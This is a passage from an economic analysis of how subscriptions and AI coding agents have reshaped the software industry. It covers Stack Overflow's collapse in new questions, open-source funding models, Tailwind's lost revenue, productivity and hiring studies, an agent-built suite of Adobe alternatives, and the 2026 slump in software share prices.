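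Adobe's share price rose even as its profit fell. The shares traded between $26 and $35 in its 2012 financial year and between $35 and $58 in 2013. The new figures probably helped raise the price, but American share prices in general rose by about 30% in 2013, and revenue from Adobe's main group of marketing services grew by 26%. A weakness of ARR is that it counts customers who are about to cancel as if they will pay for another year.

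### What subscriptions replaced

People used subscription software for the same jobs as installed software. Sales staff still recorded their customers in a CRM system, though Salesforce partly replaced older systems such as Siebel, which is still on sale. Designers still edited pictures in Photoshop and got it from the same vendor, Adobe.

Subscriptions replaced a way of delivering software and a way of charging for it. For a firm with 19 salespeople and no technical staff, even a better version of Siebel would have been a poor alternative if the firm had to install and maintain it. By the test used for Encarta, installed CRM as a category lost these buyers. Boxed design software was different because many customers would have bought another Creative Suite if Adobe had made one. The old way of paying ended because Adobe withdrew it.

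Many WordPerfect users had stopped paying and kept using the program. Subscribers also lost that option, so a vendor's revenue now follows use much more closely.

### Charging by the seat

Salesforce charges per user, or seat, so its yearly revenue from a customer is

seats × monthly price × 12

A price per account is easy to understand, and it lets a vendor charge a large company more than a small one for the same program. Revenue can also grow without new customers if existing ones add accounts. In the year to January 2006, Salesforce's number of customers rose by 47% and the average number of accounts per customer by 19%. The total number of accounts therefore rose by 76%, as did total revenue.

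Siebel also charged per user, but for a permanent licence. If a customer bought 500 licences at $1,200 each and later laid off 100 salespeople, Siebel kept the whole $600,000 and could lose only future maintenance fees. With a subscription at $75 per user a month, roughly what Salesforce earned per account, the same customer pays $450,000 a year for 500 people and $360,000 for 400. The vendor loses 20% of its revenue from that customer at the next renewal, while its costs hardly change. Adobe warned its investors that customers were not obliged to renew for the same number of seats.

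When a vendor charges by the seat, its revenue depends on how many people its customers employ, and can fall even if they value the program as much as ever. Improving the product can also reduce its revenue. If a new feature lets 400 salespeople do the work of 500, the customer benefits but needs 100 fewer seats. An AI system from another company could have the same effect.

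## AI and the products made for programmers

AI affected products for programmers earlier than most other software, because language models could answer coding questions and write short programs before they could do much office work. AI tools reduced the number of questions posted on the largest programming forum, created a new market for paid tools, and cut the income of at least one well-known open-source project.

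### Stack Overflow's lost questions

Stack Overflow is a free website, founded in 2008, where programmers post questions and vote on one another's answers. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that new questions fell from an average of 112,934 a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026, a drop of 99.1%. The table gives monthly counts from KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), which used a slightly different data source.

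| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Both counts leave out deleted questions. Moderators have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the true fall is probably steeper.

AI didn't start the decline, since questions had already fallen by 36.7% between 2017 and 2022, or nearly 9% a year. If they had kept falling at that rate, the site would still have received about 77,000 questions in September 2026. The earlier trend therefore accounts for roughly a third of the drop since 2022. Part of that trend probably came from the site's success, because a programmer who finds an old answer doesn't need to ask. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) also blames strict moderators, who closed or marked down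 nearly half of newcomers' questions.

The best early evidence that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow comes from a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and two co-authors. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other forums. The true effect may have been larger, because some people on the comparison forums used ChatGPT too. But six months of data after the release can't show how much of the later collapse AI caused.

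The drop in new questions also exaggerates Stack Overflow's loss of readers. In the site's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, while 16% said they visited more often to check the sources of AI answers. The survey probably misses many people who have stopped visiting.

For routine questions, this looks like category replacement. A better forum is unlikely to win them back, because an AI assistant replies within seconds and can read the programmer's code. The company may outlast the forum. In a reply reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), it pointed to its products for businesses and the use of its answers to train AI models.

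### From autocomplete to agents

AI coding tools have also replaced one another. The table shows how the work changed, using the example of a programmer who wants an invoicing program to charge interest on late payments.

| Kind of tool | What the programmer does | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Starts typing the calculation | Suggests the next few lines |
| Agent in the editor | Describes the change and reviews each edit | Finds and edits the files for invoices, reminders and tests |
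| Agent working alone | Describes the goal and reviews the result | Edits the files, runs the program, corrects its mistakes and returns a finished change |

GitHub Copilot was the first autocomplete tool of this kind to become widely popular. GitHub released a preview in 2021 and began charging $10 a month in 2022. Cursor, a code editor from the start-up Anysphere, became the best-known editor with a built-in agent in 2024 and 2025. In February 2025, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which works from a plain text window and needs no editor. OpenAI followed with its own agent, Codex. These kinds of product soon overlapped, as Copilot and Cursor added agents that could work alone.

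The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). No single series tracks the leading products through all three stages. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about 18% of respondents used Cursor and 10% used Claude Code. In the 2026 survey, Claude Code was the most popular coding agent at 66%, followed by Copilot at 59%. The 2026 percentages seem to cover only people who use coding agents, so they aren't comparable with those from 2025.

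Even with these gaps in the data, the lead clearly changed faster than it did among spreadsheets, where Lotus 1-2-3 stayed ahead for most of a decade. One reason is that switching is easy, since programmers instruct every agent in ordinary English and keep their code in ordinary files. Many projects also contain a page of standing instructions for agents, and several competing agents can read the same format, AGENTS.md. Malo and colleagues found about 1.1 million public files with that name. Network effects are weak too, because two programmers can use different agents on the same code. A modest improvement in a rival's model can therefore make a customer switch.

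Copilot's continued popularity suggests that a product's success doesn't depend only on its quality. Many companies already buy GitHub and other Microsoft products, so adding Copilot requires little new paperwork. Internet Explorer also benefited from reaching people through products they already had.

Public code provides another measure of use. Programmers save their work in sets of changes called commits, and some agents add a line crediting the AI to each commit. Malo and colleagues found 16.46 million public commits with these credits in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code accounted for 87% of them.

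But this credit is optional, so the 87% figure doesn't measure market share. Claude Code adds the credit unless the user turns it off, while autocomplete normally leaves no trace. If two tools each contributed to 10 million commits, and one was credited in 80% of them and the other in 10%, the first would appear to have 89% of the market. The search also misses private code and can count copied projects twice. The growth is too large to dismiss, but some of it may come from programmers moving to tools that add credits.

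### Paying for programming tools again

Many programmers who had been using free tools now pay for AI tools, which cost $20 to $200 a month according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs* (2026). The top price is $2,400 a year, close to the most BitMover charged to rent BitKeeper in 2002, before adjusting for inflation. By McVoy's arithmetic, a tool at that price would pay for itself if it saved a $200,000-a-year programmer three working days.

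A free rival eventually made BitKeeper impossible to sell, but AI tools are harder to undercut because every request to a model costs money. Volunteers have written free coding agents, but users still have to pay for a model or for a computer powerful enough to run one.

The free tools made the new paid ones easier to build. Anysphere based Cursor on the open-source code of Visual Studio Code, so it didn't have to write an editor from scratch. Programmers who switched from Visual Studio Code also found most of the menus and shortcuts familiar.

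### Open-source projects without visitors

Coding agents also build programs largely from free open-source packages, which are pieces of ready-made code for common jobs, such as reading a spreadsheet file or drawing a chart. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI and accepting the code it writes, often without reading it. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that this practice could reduce the supply of packages.

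Their argument is an economic model with the following steps.

1. A developer pays to create a package before knowing how good it will be.
2. The developer then decides whether to share it. Sharing has its own costs, such as writing instructions and fixing faults.
3. Sharing brings a return for each user who deals with the project directly. Someone who reads the instructions may buy a related product, report a fault or offer the developer a job.
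4. When an agent chooses and installs the package, the user may never learn its name, so the developer gets no return from that user.
5. Fewer packages earn enough to cover the cost of sharing, so developers share fewer and start fewer.
6. With fewer good packages to build on, new software becomes more expensive to write, which discourages developers further.

AI also has a positive effect in the model, because it makes existing packages easier to use and new ones easier to write. The result depends on which effect is stronger.

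Let v be the share of use that goes through AI, r₀ the return per user before AI, and t the cost of sharing a package. The return per user falls to r₀(1 − v), and the number of packages that developers share is

k × r₀(1 − v)/t

where k is a constant. If the return per user halves, a package needs twice as many users to cover its costs. The total number of users is fixed, so only half as many packages can attract enough of them. The next table applies the formulas of Koren and colleagues with the values they prefer. The last column includes the benefit of easier use.

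| Share of use through AI | Packages started | Packages shared | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | –33% | –30% | –13% |
| 50% | –54% | –50% | –23% |
| 70% | –74% | –70% | –36% |
| 90% | –93% | –90% | –58% |

At 70%, AI makes developing a package about 12% cheaper, but the return per user falls by 70%, so the saving is far too small to make up for the loss.

### What would reverse the result

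The model's result changes if only professional developers use AI and everyone else still deals with projects directly. With the same values and 70% use among developers, developers start 16% more packages, share as many as before, and raise the average quality by 5%. Koren and colleagues regard this as the short run. So far, the supply of new packages looks more like this case. Malo and colleagues found that after coding agents arrived in February 2025, the number of new packages on crates.io, the main collection for the language Rust, grew by 123% a year, compared with 19% a year in the period before. These counts measure how many packages are published, not how many developers will still be fixing faults in five years.

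Income that doesn't depend on visits would also help. At 70% AI use, the return per user could fall by only 11% before developers started fewer packages than they did without AI. If AI users brought in nothing, about 84% of the original income would have to come from sources such as grants and company contracts. Alternatively, AI companies could pay developers each time an agent used their package, much as Spotify pays musicians. Koren and colleagues favour this approach because coding agents already record which packages they install.

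Many important projects already have such income. IBM paid for Eclipse and Apple paid for LLVM because free tools helped them sell other things, and neither company depended on visitors to a project's website. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly in employees' time. Other contributors enjoy the work. The assumption that returns depend on direct use best fits small companies that give away a package and sell related products or services to its users.

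The cost of sharing, t, is fixed in the model, although AI could change it a great deal. If agents wrote the instructions and fixed the faults, and both t and the return per user fell by 70%, developers would share as many packages as before. AI can also raise this cost. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said that about 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were worthless AI-generated submissions, which took volunteers hours to check.

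Even with fewer packages, users could be better off if AI helps them enough. With 70% AI use and the model's other preferred values, they break even when the option of using AI makes software about 2.2 times as useful to them. The model's figure is about 1.5, based on trials of early AI assistants that raised productivity by 26% to 56%. Current agents may do better, which makes this one of the weaker parts of the forecast. The model also uses an estimate of how easily users switch between packages that comes from a study of video games, because nobody had measured this for open-source software.

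Later work has repeated the argument more than it has tested it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the same two opposing effects. Malo and colleagues cite the model as a theoretical warning.

### Tailwind's income

The best-known example is Tailwind CSS, a free package for styling web pages. Its owner, Tailwind Labs, sold ready-made page designs for a one-time payment of $299. Developers who searched for help with Tailwind landed on its documentation and saw the paid designs there. Once AI assistants could answer the same questions inside the code editor, many developers had no reason to visit the documentation.

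In January 2026 Tailwind's founder, Adam Wathan, laid off three of his four engineers. In comments quoted by Willison (2026), he said that Tailwind was more popular than ever, but that visits to its instructions had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. He had recently calculated that the company had about six months of money left, according to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*. He also rejected a volunteer's proposal to publish the instructions in a form easier for AI models to read. That version did not mention the paid products, so it would have helped Tailwind's users but lost the company customers.

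Lost visits can explain only part of the fall in revenue that Wathan blamed on AI. Visits fell by 40% and revenue by 80%, so revenue per visit also fell by about two thirds, assuming that both figures cover the same period. PPC Land points to free competitors such as shadcn/ui, and to Tailwind's lifetime licences, which gave existing customers no reason to pay again. AI probably also reduced demand for the designs, since an assistant can produce a decent page design on request. Koren and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of direct competition.

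Several companies, including Google and the web-hosting company Vercel, offered sponsorship within two days of the announcement. The highest tier cost $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year. Tailwind had advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $300,000, so it would need four or five sponsors at that tier to pay for one engineer.

In September the team joined Shopify, which makes software for online shops and uses Tailwind in its own products. Wathan (2026) reported in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that Tailwind had more than 110 million installations a week, and promised that it would remain open source. Tailwind Labs stopped selling its paid products to new customers. The free package survived, as Eclipse did, because a larger company had its own reasons to pay for it. A less popular project might not have found such a buyer.

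### Where future AI models will learn

AI models learned to program partly from Stack Overflow answers and open-source code. If people stop adding to these sources because they use AI instead, later models will have less new material to learn from.

Suppose a new version of a popular package contains a confusing change. In 2015 one programmer might have asked about it on Stack Overflow, and thousands of others could have read the answer. AI companies could later have trained on it. In 2026 each of those programmers is more likely to ask an assistant. Even if they all find the solution, it stays in private conversations, where other programmers can't read or correct it. The company that runs the assistant may be able to learn from these conversations if its privacy terms allow it, but its competitors can't.

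The decline in new questions is well documented, but the evidence on who has left is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors found that experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts in the first six months, with no significant change in the quality of posts. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with the best reputations were leaving at an increasing rate. Experts may have started leaving later than beginners, or the two studies may have defined experience differently.

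There is no sign yet that this has made AI models worse at programming overall. Koren and colleagues report that the best model in a 2024 test solved under 2% of a set of real software faults, while a model from the same family solved 74% by early 2026. Stack Overflow lost most of its remaining questions over the same period. AI companies have other sources of training material, including official instructions and paid experts. They can also have a model write code, run it and learn from whether it works, without a human answer.

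However, these tests are a poor guide to the risk because they mostly involve older packages that people discussed in public for years. A shortage of public answers would do the most harm with new or rarely used packages, and with questions that can't be settled by running the code, such as which of two working designs will be easier to maintain. Stack Overflow is testing a service where agents can share solutions, which could replace some of the lost material if enough of those solutions are correct.

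## How much AI-written code becomes software that people use

By October 2026, coding agents could build a web application from a short description and get most of it working. Malo and colleagues collected the scores of nine recent models on Vibe Code Bench, which gives an agent up to five hours to build each application. The models averaged between 86% and 92% on the functional tests. The share of applications that pass every test can be much lower. If an application has ten independent tests and the agent has a 92% chance of passing each, it has only a 43% chance of passing all ten. The benchmark also supplies a prepared environment and doesn't measure security or upkeep.

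Agents can also handle much longer tasks than before. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This was 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 17 hours for the leading model of April 2026, slightly beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably with its tasks. At an 80% success rate, the April model managed only about 3 hours. METR no longer updates the series. If the length has kept doubling every 129 days, in line with the trend since 2023, the best agents would succeed half the time on tasks of 40 hours, a full working week, around December 2026.

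### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures what happened after more than 100,000 GitHub developers began using AI tools. It combines public records with Microsoft's confidential data on Copilot use.

The study matched each new user of a tool with a developer who never adopted it and had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. It used the earlier year because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately. It then compared each developer's weekly output with that person's average before the adoption date. Its preferred figures cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed.

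The table shows the percentage increases. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can review, and a release is a numbered version for users. The last column is the sum of the other three.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
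| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | – | 31 |

Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when the first kind of agent was added and 180% with both kinds of agent. The number of projects rose by only about 50% and releases by about 30%. There is no release figure for agents working alone because they couldn't publish releases themselves.

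The 180% increase is a sum of effects measured in different groups of developers. The autocomplete figure comes from people who adopted Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025. Many of the second group probably used autocomplete already, in which case multiplying the effects would make more sense than adding them. Commits would then be up by about 230% and releases by about 33%, which would widen the gap between them.

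The figures also average each developer's percentage change, so they exaggerate the growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Agents working alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

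People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a tool without AI that packages programs so they run on any computer. Docker users' commits rose by 23% in the long run, compared with 109% for agent users. Even if busy periods caused the whole 23%, most of the increase among agent users would remain.

The release figure is less certain because it covers only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, and because it varies a lot between tools. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted Codex or used only the agent in Copilot's editor.

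A randomised trial by Joel Becker and three co-authors found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 19%. Because the trial was randomised, busy periods can't have distorted the result, but it tested early tools on code the developers already knew well.

### A limit set by human work

More code leads to few extra releases if people still have to review, test and combine it. Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. An elasticity of 0.25 means that if AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, producers raise the ratio of AI work to human work by only 0.25%. (The price elasticity of demand, used earlier for compilers, describes buyers instead.)

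Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between the work arriving from one stage of development and the human effort needed at the next. With A for the AI's input, H for human effort, σ for the elasticity and w for the weight on the AI's input, output is

Y = (w × A^ρ + (1 − w) × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. If the two inputs have equal weights, the formula becomes

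Y = (0.5A^−3 + 0.5H^−3)^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1, so output does too.

| AI input (A) | Human effort (H) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.00 |

If human effort stays the same, ten times as much AI input raises output by only 26%, and unlimited AI input adds almost nothing more. If the elasticity were 0.5, unlimited AI input could at most double output, which is the same as Brooks's limit when half of the work is accidental.

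The fourth row shows how much the result depends on keeping human effort fixed. Suppose a developer spends some of the time saved on writing code reviewing it instead. AI input then rises fivefold instead of tenfold, but human effort on the later work rises by half, and output rises by 87%. Demirer and colleagues left out such changes because including them would have made the model too hard to solve.

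Their own estimate uses a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage's output instead of 0.5 and applies the formula five times, once for each step from lines of code to releases. Each step reduces the gain further. With their values, the 228% increase in code from autocomplete should raise releases by about 9%, close to the measured 10%. Even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%.

This close match is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers chose the two values to fit the five autocomplete results. They call the exercise suggestive and don't claim to have identified how software production works. Agents have already exceeded the ceiling, increasing releases by 20%, probably because they also do some of the later work. For example, agents working alone increased pull requests more than commits, since they can create pull requests themselves.

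If AI also did the reviewing and testing, it would in effect supply part of H. In the last two rows, a tenfold rise in AI input multiplies output by 2.5 if the capacity for the later work doubles, and by ten if that capacity also rises tenfold. People would still have to decide what to build and whether the result is good enough. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer told Eastwood that AI can relieve bottlenecks that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. He also suggested smaller teams and moving staff to the final stages of development.

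The developers in the study adopted their tools by December 2025, and the records of their work end in March 2026, before the newest models came out. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the effects of later models may well be larger. But nobody has yet used newer data to check whether software releases have caught up with commits.

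### More new apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store received roughly 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play fell over a long period to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000 a month. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

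Use did not rise with the number of apps. For each month's new apps, the study added up ratings on Apple's store, or downloads on the others, over the first three months. These totals were roughly flat for Apple and Google and fell for Chrome, where they had already been falling before coding agents arrived. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

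Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps didn't help people find ones that suited them better, but their figures don't quite support that. If 40,000 new apps appear in a month and 21% get at least ten ratings, 8,400 apps have found a small audience. If 80,000 appear and 14% get that many ratings, 11,200 have. The share falls by a third, but customers can choose from more apps that somebody uses. Apple's monthly total had at least doubled by April 2026, so the number of apps with a small audience has probably grown.

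Flat totals also have more than one possible cause. The new apps may be worse, but people have limited time for apps, a good one can be hard to find among 100,000 others, and three months is a short time to find customers. The marketplaces don't include programs that people write for themselves or their colleagues.

### New packages and projects

The amount of code has also grown in collections of open-source packages and across GitHub since agents arrived. The table gives some of the counts from Malo and colleagues. PyPI is the main collection of Python packages, and a push sends a developer's commits to GitHub.

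| Measure | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in new PyPI packages | 1% (December 2022 to January 2025) | 23% (since February 2025) |
| Yearly growth in pushes to GitHub | 15% (earlier average) | 80% (first quarter of 2026) |
| Developer accounts added to GitHub per quarter | 5.9 million (2023 and 2024) | 13.7 million (first quarter of 2026) |
| New projects shown on the forum Hacker News per month | 823 (early 2022) | 3,846 (year to September 2026) |

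New public projects on GitHub also rose by 67% in a year. Pushes increased in 99% of the 184 economies that GitHub tracks.

The number of new packages on PyPI had been growing by 26% a year before ChatGPT, so the recent 23% growth is only a return to about the earlier rate. The faster growth in Rust packages on crates.io has no such precedent. Growth also sped up on both sites among packages with at least two versions, so people didn't abandon all the extra packages after the first version.

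The timing doesn't prove that agents caused the increase. When Malo and colleagues tried different dates for the change in trend, the best fit was August 2024 for PyPI, six months before Claude Code appeared, and August 2025 for crates.io. Spam and changes in the sites' rules could also affect the counts.

Package downloads also sped up, including on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. But automated systems often download the same packages again each time they test a program, so download counts are a poor measure of how many people use the resulting software.

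A larger share of new projects are now meant as alternatives to existing products. Developers described 3.3 of every 100,000 new GitHub projects as an "open source alternative" in 2022, and 11.9 in the year to September 2026. Most of this increase came after February 2025.

### Twelve office and design programs in twelve days

The most ambitious of these alternatives is the Craft suite. Its developer is the software engineer Brandon Thomas, according to gen-ai.news' *Someone Rebuilt Free, Open-Source Versions of Photoshop, Premiere, and Lightroom Using AI* (2026). Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, the project created twelve programs as alternatives to products from Adobe, Microsoft, Autodesk and Avid. The next table uses data that Malo and colleagues collected on 12 October and includes the project's own estimates of how ready each program was for real work.

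| Program | Product it aims at | Lines of code | Successful automated runs | Ready for real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoCraft | Adobe Photoshop | 443,000 | 59% | 45% |
| FilmCraft | Adobe Premiere Pro | 372,000 | 68% | 56% |
| VectorCraft | Adobe Illustrator | 371,000 | 87% | 62% |
| EffectCraft | Adobe After Effects | 320,000 | 70% | 45% |
| LightCraft | Adobe Lightroom | 209,000 | 59% | 61% |
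| PdfCraft | Adobe Acrobat Pro | 195,000 | 48% | 49% |
| WordCraft | Microsoft Word | 155,000 | 70% | 60% |
| CADCraft | Autodesk AutoCAD | 146,000 | 57% | 38% |
| DesignCraft | Adobe InDesign | 123,000 | 69% | 47% |
| GridCraft | Microsoft Excel | 114,000 | 47% | 50% |
| DeckCraft | Microsoft PowerPoint | 111,000 | 76% | 55% |
| SoundCraft | Avid Pro Tools | 73,000 | 54% | 40% |

The automated runs build or test the code after a change. Some are for changes that outsiders proposed, so a failed run doesn't always mean that the published program is broken.

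In twelve days the suite grew to 2.6 million lines and received 11,760 commits. At least 61% of the commits credited an AI, most often Claude Opus 5.5. Each project contained instructions for agents to work on their own and to ask a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets such as passwords. Some of the code may predate those twelve days, because several projects imported earlier work.

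By crediting a lone developer, *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite* (Leong, 2026) understates how many people took part, since 876 outsiders proposed changes to the code and 2,075 reported faults or requested features.

The amount of code is a poor guide to progress here. PhotoCraft has the most code but is one of the less finished programs, while WordCraft has about a third as much and a higher rating. By the COCOMO II formula, used earlier to value open-source software, the twelve programs would take about 13,500 person-months to write, which would cost $67 million at $5,000 a month. Their own developers gave them a median rating of 50%, so an estimate based on lines of code is now a very weak measure of a program's value or the effort that went into it.

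Software that is half ready also doesn't necessarily do half the work. For instance, Adobe's file formats have features that few people use, but a designer whose client sends a file with one of those features can't finish the job in software that doesn't support it.

*ArtCraft review* (Popular AI, 2026) tested the programs in mid-October and judged that they could "not yet" replace Adobe's for most professionals. PhotoCraft could edit real images, VectorCraft was good enough for ordinary illustrations, and PdfCraft handled everyday tasks. But the programs performed unevenly, lacked professional features, and were unreliable at exchanging files with other programs. They might already satisfy someone who only crops photographs or merges PDF files.

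By late November, ArtCraft's *Capable open source tools* had grown to seventeen programs. The five additions included programs for animation and interface design. The list still labelled PhotoCraft "Early alpha" and FilmCraft "In development". The additions fit the general pattern, in which agents make it much easier to start a program than to finish one.

It is unclear how many people use the suite regularly. Its files had been downloaded 4.1 million times by 12 October, but that includes automatic updates, and many people probably tried the programs once out of curiosity. ArtCraft also promotes an AI image and video app on the same website. The free programs could pay for themselves by attracting customers to that app, as free programming tools did for IBM and Microsoft.

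### Hiring at companies that adopted Copilot

If companies can produce more code with the same staff, they may hire fewer programmers, or they may take on more projects and hire as many as before. Raymond and Dillon studied this in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which covers 5,414 large firms that employ 38% of American programmers. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot and owns GitHub, the source of the adoption data.

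Raymond and Dillon studied Copilot's effects using the dates on which firms were due to review their existing GitHub contracts. The firms had set these dates before GitHub launched the version of Copilot for companies, and a review made it easier to add Copilot because the legal, security and purchasing staff were already meeting. Simply comparing firms with and without Copilot would be misleading, because the firms that adopted it had been hiring faster beforehand. Technical hiring had also begun to fall in March 2022, ten months before the launch.

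A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for one. The reviewed firms hired about 51 technical workers per quarter, compared with about 55 before the launch. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole difference came from firms that adopted it because of a review, and Copilot reduced those firms' technical hiring by 29%, to about 39 workers per quarter.

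The assumption seems reasonable, because reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of workers such as accountants. But the 29% applies only to firms that adopted because a review was due, and firms that were more eager or more reluctant to adopt may have reacted differently.

The firms did not dismiss more people, and their total number of technical workers did not change measurably in the first year. The reduction in hiring was concentrated in junior jobs that consist mostly of coding. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones stayed the same. New recruits to the experienced jobs had about 1.3 more years of experience than earlier recruits.

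This is what one would expect if code has become plentiful but the ability to judge it is still scarce. But the study doesn't measure how much software the firms produced, so it can't show whether they released more with the staff they had. It also covers only large employers, and some of the juniors they turned away may have found programming work elsewhere.

The data end in June 2025, when Copilot's main functions for these firms were autocomplete and a chat window. Agents do more of the work firms used to give to juniors, so the effect may have grown since. Experienced engineers usually start in junior jobs, so if firms keep hiring fewer juniors, they could eventually run short of people to review what agents write.

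## Whether customers stop buying software they can have written for them

On 2 February 2026, Anthropic announced a plug-in that let its Claude Cowork assistant review contracts and draft nondisclosure agreements. Within 24 hours, technology companies had lost $285 billion in market value, with software vendors among the worst hit (Kahn, 2026, *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*). Investors feared that companies would stop paying vendors for business software and instead use an AI model to do the same work or a coding agent to write their own software.

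INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?* reports a larger loss, nearly $1 trillion in a few days, and attributes it instead to an essay by Citrini Research, which predicted that AI would consume the software industry. But Citrini published the essay in late February, about three weeks after the fall began, so the essay can only have prolonged the fall.

Software shares partly recovered by late March and then fell again. IGV, a fund of North American software shares, rose 41% between 13 April and 12 October, according to *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026). Most of that rise made up for earlier losses. The fund ended the period 5% above its level at the start of the year, so it had been about 26% below that level in mid-April. In June it lost more than 16% in nine trading days, as Yang reported on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

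By late November, the software companies in the S&P 500 were slightly down for the year as a group, but Herbert (2026), writing in the Financial Times, found that investors had begun to separate likely winners from likely losers. The table combines her figures with ServiceNow figures from AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026) and Salesforce figures from Lange's *Salesforce's Revenue Grew 13%, but Its Stock Is Down 30% This Year* (2026).

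| Company | Main products | Share price change in 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Security | +89% | Late November |
| CrowdStrike | Security | +72% | Late November |
| Salesforce | Sales and customer records | –30% | 4 December |
| Adobe | Design | Down more than 30% | Late November |
| ServiceNow | Handling requests within companies | –43% | 20 November |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting | –58% | Late November |

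Security companies gained because customers worried more about attackers who use AI. An analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) said investors had stopped seeing AI as a threat to these companies and now saw their products as essential for using it. In August, *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) had called the whole decline a misguided panic. That looks right for security software but premature for the rest of the table.

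Fear of AI doesn't explain every fall in software shares. Salesforce fell 9.5% on 17 November with no company-specific news. AktienCheck lists two explanations from market commentators: a series of technology failures had worried investors, and fund managers were selling software shares to make room for Anthropic's stock market listing. Moadel (2026), in *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*, attributes ServiceNow's 19% fall in one day in October to slower contract growth, even though its revenue beat forecasts.

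### Lower share prices but higher revenue

Salesforce reported revenue of $11.63 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 13% from a year earlier. Its shares still fell more than 10% after the announcement, because it forecast growth of only 8% to 10% for the next quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*).

Most of that apparent slowdown comes from an acquisition. In November 2025 Salesforce bought Informatica, a data management company unrelated to Informatics, the maker of MARK IV. According to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026), Informatica contributed $470 million to the latest quarter. It contributed nothing to the same quarter a year earlier. Without Informatica, revenue would have grown between 8% and 9%. In the next quarter, both years' figures will include Informatica for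 most of the period, so the forecast implies the rest of the business will grow about as fast as before.

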